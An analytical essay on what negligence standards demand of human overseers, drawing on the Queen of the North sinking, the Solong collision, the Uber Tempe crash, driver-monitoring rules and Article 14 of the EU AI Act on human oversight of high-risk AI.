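Lilgert was charged with criminal negligence causing death. The Crown had to prove that his conduct was a marked and substantial departure from that of a reasonable person, and that a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen a serious risk of bodily harm. It did not have to prove that Lilgert himself foresaw that risk. The Court of Appeal said in 2014 that the jurors knew they were to compare him with a reasonably prudent mariner.

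The sentencing decision, *R. v. Lilgert* (2013), also concentrates on what Lilgert failed to do. He missed a required course change and kept the ship at full cruising speed, and the navigational aids would have shown the error if he had used them properly. The judge called this a "complete abdication of responsibility" and sentenced him to four years. CTV News' *Officer given 4 years in jail over fatal B.C. ferry sinking* quotes her as saying "I know what he was not doing," which she gave as her reason for not needing to speculate about what he was doing on the bridge.

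Canadian law leaves a defense for a careful officer who was mistaken, so it does not impose a duty always to be aware. Van Winsen and Dekker still have a point to the extent that a prudent mariner keeps track of where the ship is, and prosecutors may well have put it to the jury in those terms. Lilgert testified that he had ordered at least two turns and was watching the radar. According to CTV News' *Judge tells jury to acquit if they believe crew member*, the judge told the jurors that they had to acquit him if they believed this. He would then have gone free even though, by his own account, the island took him by surprise. In another Canadian case, a freighter hit a sailboat in the St. Lawrence Seaway and killed two of the sailboat's crew. The court dismissed the charges against the freighter's pilot because he had shown the diligence expected of a seaman.

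Lilgert's appeals failed. According to *Mack's Criminal Law Bulletin*, the Court of Appeal refused to consider whether the law of criminal negligence was constitutional, because his lawyers had not raised the question at trial. The Supreme Court of Canada (2015) declined to hear the case.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) used the phrase that van Winsen and Dekker objected to in its account of the sinking, writing that unsafe practices on the ship contributed to "the loss of situational awareness by the bridge team". CTV News reported that nobody shared the board's findings with the jury.

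TSB's *Marine Investigation Report M06W0052* also gives a more sympathetic explanation of the missed turn. At 12:02:34, Lilgert radioed that the ship was approaching Sainty Point. In the next few minutes, a squall cut visibility, a fishing boat ahead disappeared from the radar, and he and the quartermaster resumed a personal conversation. People who are interrupted during a routine sometimes skip a step and believe they have done it. The investigators concluded that Lilgert had probably done this, and that he believed he had ordered and verified the turn.

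If they are right, he began the crossing with a false belief that many competent people might have formed. That belief helps explain why he relaxed, since the next turn on the planned route was 27 minutes away. It does much less to excuse his conduct over the following 14 minutes. The investigators listed ten basic practices that the bridge team had neglected. Three of them could each have corrected the belief: verifying the new course, plotting the ship's position and identifying the navigation lights.

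The evidence for the neglect came mostly from the ship's electronic chart system, which a diving expedition recovered from the wreck. The ferry had no voyage data recorder, so what the two said was not recorded. The ship's track strongly indicates that nobody turned it, but it is poor evidence of where an officer looked. Lilgert could have glanced at the radar and misread it, but he is unlikely to have kept misreading it for 14 minutes, so the length of the straight track supports the inference that he was not checking at all.

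Lilgert's chart display was too dim to read, and the alarms that could have warned him were off or unavailable. Both facts could explain his ignorance, but someone judging his conduct would also want to know who was responsible for each. Lilgert had dimmed the display himself to keep its glare from interfering with the view outside. The investigators traced the silent alarms to a lack of company policies on how to set up the system.

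### A captain who said he knew

On March 10, 2025, the container ship *Solong* ran at 16 knots into the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the Humber estuary in England. The collision killed Mark Pernia, a seaman at the bow. In February 2026 a jury convicted the *Solong*'s captain, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. The Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over 'exceptionally bad' negligence* (2026) describes the offense as a failure to take any action to prevent the crash.

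The verdict did not establish whether Motin had known about the tanker. The judge, Andrew Baker, had to decide this for the sentence because English guidelines treat "blatant disregard for a very high risk of death" as a more serious form of the offense. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) considered whether Motin had failed to keep a proper lookout and not seen the tanker until about the moment of impact, or had seen it but neither avoided it nor raised the alarm.

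Motin said he identified the risk of collision when the tanker was eight nautical miles away, watched it by eye from three, and planned to turn at one. He said he then tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering, failed, and wrongly concluded that the steering was broken. If this was true, he would have passed a freeze probe ten minutes before the collision, because he could have said where the tanker was and that the ships would collide unless he turned.

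Baker did not believe him, for reasons that included the following.

| Evidence | Why it suggested that Motin had not seen the tanker |
|---|---|
| The *Solong* was in good working order and hit an anchored ship head-on at full speed | Ignorance was the likeliest explanation, other things being equal |
| For a minute after the impact, Motin only pulled back the throttle | He did not act like someone who had been bracing for a collision |
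| He told his crew nothing about a steering problem | A captain who thought he had lost steering would probably have mentioned it |
| His wife's messages that afternoon | He seemed to have told her that he had not seen the tanker |
| He never ordered a crash stop | He knew this emergency maneuver and believed he had room for it |

Inferring what Motin knew from the collision alone would invite the criticism that accident investigators face for circular reasoning. The messages and the conversations with the crew are better evidence of what he knew because they don't depend on the fact that he hit something. Baker wrote that no single point was proof, but that together the points made it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout for about three-quarters of an hour.

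This finding helped Motin. Baker thought him grossly negligent either way, but considered it worse to see the tanker and sail on than to miss it. Yet under Endsley's definition, a captain who saw the tanker would have better SA than one who missed it. Endsley separates what people know from what they do about it, so this is no objection to her definition. But it does mean that "he lost situation awareness" can't measure guilt, because here it describes the lesser fault.

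In *R v Vladimir Motin* (2026), Baker put the offense at the very top of the medium range, at seven years, and took off one year for mitigation. He would have given the mitigation more weight if Motin had not knowingly and routinely sailed without a bridge navigational watch alarm, which international rules require. The alarm sounds if the officer on watch shows no sign of activity for a set time. Baker did not find that it would have prevented the collision, so in counting the habit against Motin he must have been judging the conduct rather than its results.

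The alarm is a crude process measure. An officer who presses the reset button every few minutes shows that he is awake, but he may still not have seen the tanker.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Uber had much better evidence about the operator of its automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, because it had pointed a camera at her. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it, outside a crosswalk. The operator's job was to watch the road and the system and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

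| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent, and its design leaves the response to the operator |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | She begins to steer left |

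The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet she used to interact with the system. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it around the time of the crash, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. This finding concerns her conduct, and investigators ruled out ignorance of the system as a factor. She had passed a three-week course that covered the system's limitations and had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. She told investigators that she routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. She lacked current knowledge of the road, which she could have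 had by looking at it. Investigators found that nothing blocked her view of the pedestrian for the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and received three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, criminal negligence means failing to perceive a substantial risk that a reasonable person would have perceived, when that failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Endangerment requires recklessness, which means being aware of such a risk and consciously disregarding it. The operator therefore admitted to a more knowing state of mind than the original charge required, though she only had to know that not watching the road was dangerous, not that someone was crossing.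 Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between her account and the video.

The NTSB also judged the people who were supposed to oversee the operator. Uber could review the camera footage but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, but it kept no record of how many checks it made, so nobody can tell whether those 18 were most of the offenders or a small fraction. Company policy was to dismiss anyone who broke the rule, but Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's footage, and she had recently received a reward for her performance.

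Uber's managers, much like the operator, had a way to check, but nothing had gone badly enough to make them use it. They had also made her job harder. In the fall of 2017 Uber stopped putting a second person in each car, and the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking were off while Uber's own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations even if the driver did nothing. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company.

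### What eyes and hands can establish

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, and send a report to a supervisor. Rules for ordinary cars now require something similar. UN Regulation No. 171 took effect in 2024 and covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. The car must monitor the driver for signs of disengagement, such as hands off the wheel or eyes turned away from the parts of the scene that matter for driving. It must warn a disengaged driver and escalate the warning if the driver does not respond.

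Suppose the car in Tempe had sounded a warning chime whenever the operator looked away from the road for five seconds. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it, so the last chime would have come just as she raised her eyes, too late to help. But she had been looking down for long periods throughout the trip, so the chime would have sounded repeatedly during the previous quarter of an hour and might have changed her behavior well before the pedestrian stepped into the road.

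A driver who keeps both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road will satisfy the monitor, regardless of what they notice or understand. People can look straight at something and not take it in, as nine airline pilots did with a mode display in a 2007 simulator study. The driver may also see the road well but misunderstand the car. A driver who wrongly believes the system will brake for a stopped truck may watch the truck get closer and do nothing until it is too late, and a camera would still record that driver as attentive.

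Regulators can reasonably accept monitoring of the eyes and hands, because a car can track these continuously but can't stop every few minutes to test what the driver knows. Monitoring is also better at detecting that a driver is unaware than at confirming awareness, since a driver who has not looked at the road for ten seconds almost certainly does not know what is on it. But "engaged" in the regulation describes what the driver's eyes and hands are doing, and does not establish that the driver was aware.

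### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 demands more understanding from the overseer than the driving rules do. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use (paragraph 1), so as to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The company supplying the system may build them in or specify them for the organization using it (paragraph 3).

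Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a), first half | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations | Understanding |
| 4(a), second half | Monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies | Monitoring |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Understanding, of the overseer's own weaknesses |
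| 4(c) | Correctly interpret its output | Understanding |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Intervention |
| 4(e) | Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Intervention |

Most of the understanding in this list is about the system rather than the situation. Knowing that a lending program is unreliable for self-employed applicants is the kind of fixed knowledge that Endsley leaves out of SA. Interpreting a particular score correctly is closer to her Level 2. No clause requires the overseer to know that the decision now on the screen is wrong. The closest is the second half of 4(a), which is about being able to detect anomalies.

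The Tempe case shows why the two halves of 4(a) need separate tests. The operator had learned what the car could and could not do but did not monitor it, so a company that tested its overseers only on the manual would have passed her.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps less if both people are likely to make the same mistake. If each would accept a false match 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will accept it only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same blurred photograph and the two men being compared look alike, the figure could be close to 20%, though the records would look the same in either case.

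Article 14 requires the system's provider to design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 places no duties on the overseer, so a loan officer who approves a bad decision does not breach it, though an employer or a court might hold her responsible on other grounds. In Tempe, by contrast, only the operator was prosecuted.

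Under the 2024 text, these requirements were to apply from August 2, 2026, to most high-risk uses, and a year later to AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so the requirements may take effect later than the 2024 text states.

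Because paragraph 4 concerns what people are *able* to do, a provider can't show compliance with only a manual and a stop button. Someone has to check whether real overseers understand the output and notice when it is wrong. Some 2026 research measures only part of this. Wang and colleagues relied on self-ratings. Dissanayake and colleagues came closer by recording how people handled code with a hidden defect. To test compliance with Article 14 this way, a researcher would also have to ask each participant whether the code was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it.

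### When there is little to notice

In all three fatal cases, ordinary checks could have revealed the danger. The *Solong*'s radar had picked up the tanker more than half an hour before the collision, Gil Island was on the chart, and the pedestrian was in plain view. An overseer who did the expected checks would very probably have known of the danger, so the court's choice of standard makes little practical difference. The standards lead to different results when a careful check would not have revealed the problem.

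Suppose two loan officers each oversee an AI system that makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong. The files contain enough information to identify three of the errors. Ines reads every file, catches those three and raises no false alarms. Paul approves every decision without reading the files.

| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions caught | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
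| Correct beliefs about whether a decision was right | 993 (99.3%) | 990 (99.0%) |

An examiner who scored only Ines's and Paul's beliefs would find almost no difference between them, because the system is nearly always right and so is anyone who trusts it. If the bank investigated only the decisions that caused harm, Ines would be at fault seven times under a knowledge standard, for errors she could not have detected. A conduct standard is plainly a better way to decide whom to blame. Under it, Ines would never be at fault, and Paul would be at fault in all 1,000 cases, including the 990 in which he was right.

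The conduct standard protects borrowers less well. Seven of the ten wrong decisions go through even though Ines has done everything anyone could ask. The standard is flawed because she can meet it however little the system reveals, and her employer can then cite her diligence as proof that the system is under control. Only the bank or its supplier can put more information in the files. The NTSB's criticisms of Uber and the duties in Article 14 are aimed at those in that position.

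Officers can also satisfy a conduct standard just for show. A third officer, Rosa, opens every file for 20 seconds and reads none of them, yet her log looks as good as Ines's. The bank could expose her by planting 100 errors of the same kind as the original ten. Ines should catch about 30 of them, and Rosa and Paul none. The bank would learn that Rosa isn't reading, and also that reading catches fewer than a third of the errors, which it couldn't have learned from Ines's log. A test of knowledge is therefore the right way to find out whether a check is worth requiring. Once the bank knows that a check is worth requiring, it can fairly judge its staff by whether they carry it out.

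If Ines learned that result, she could also tell the bank that she can't vouch for the decisions she approves. Overseers often know when they can't vouch for something, even if they can't find the errors themselves, like the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* who let code through without fully understanding it. The courts' reasoning in Motin's case suggests that approving decisions despite that doubt is worse than simple ignorance, since a person who recognizes a risk has a chance to stop that an unaware person lacks. It is fair to hold this against an overseer only if she has the authority to refuse and the time to do so.
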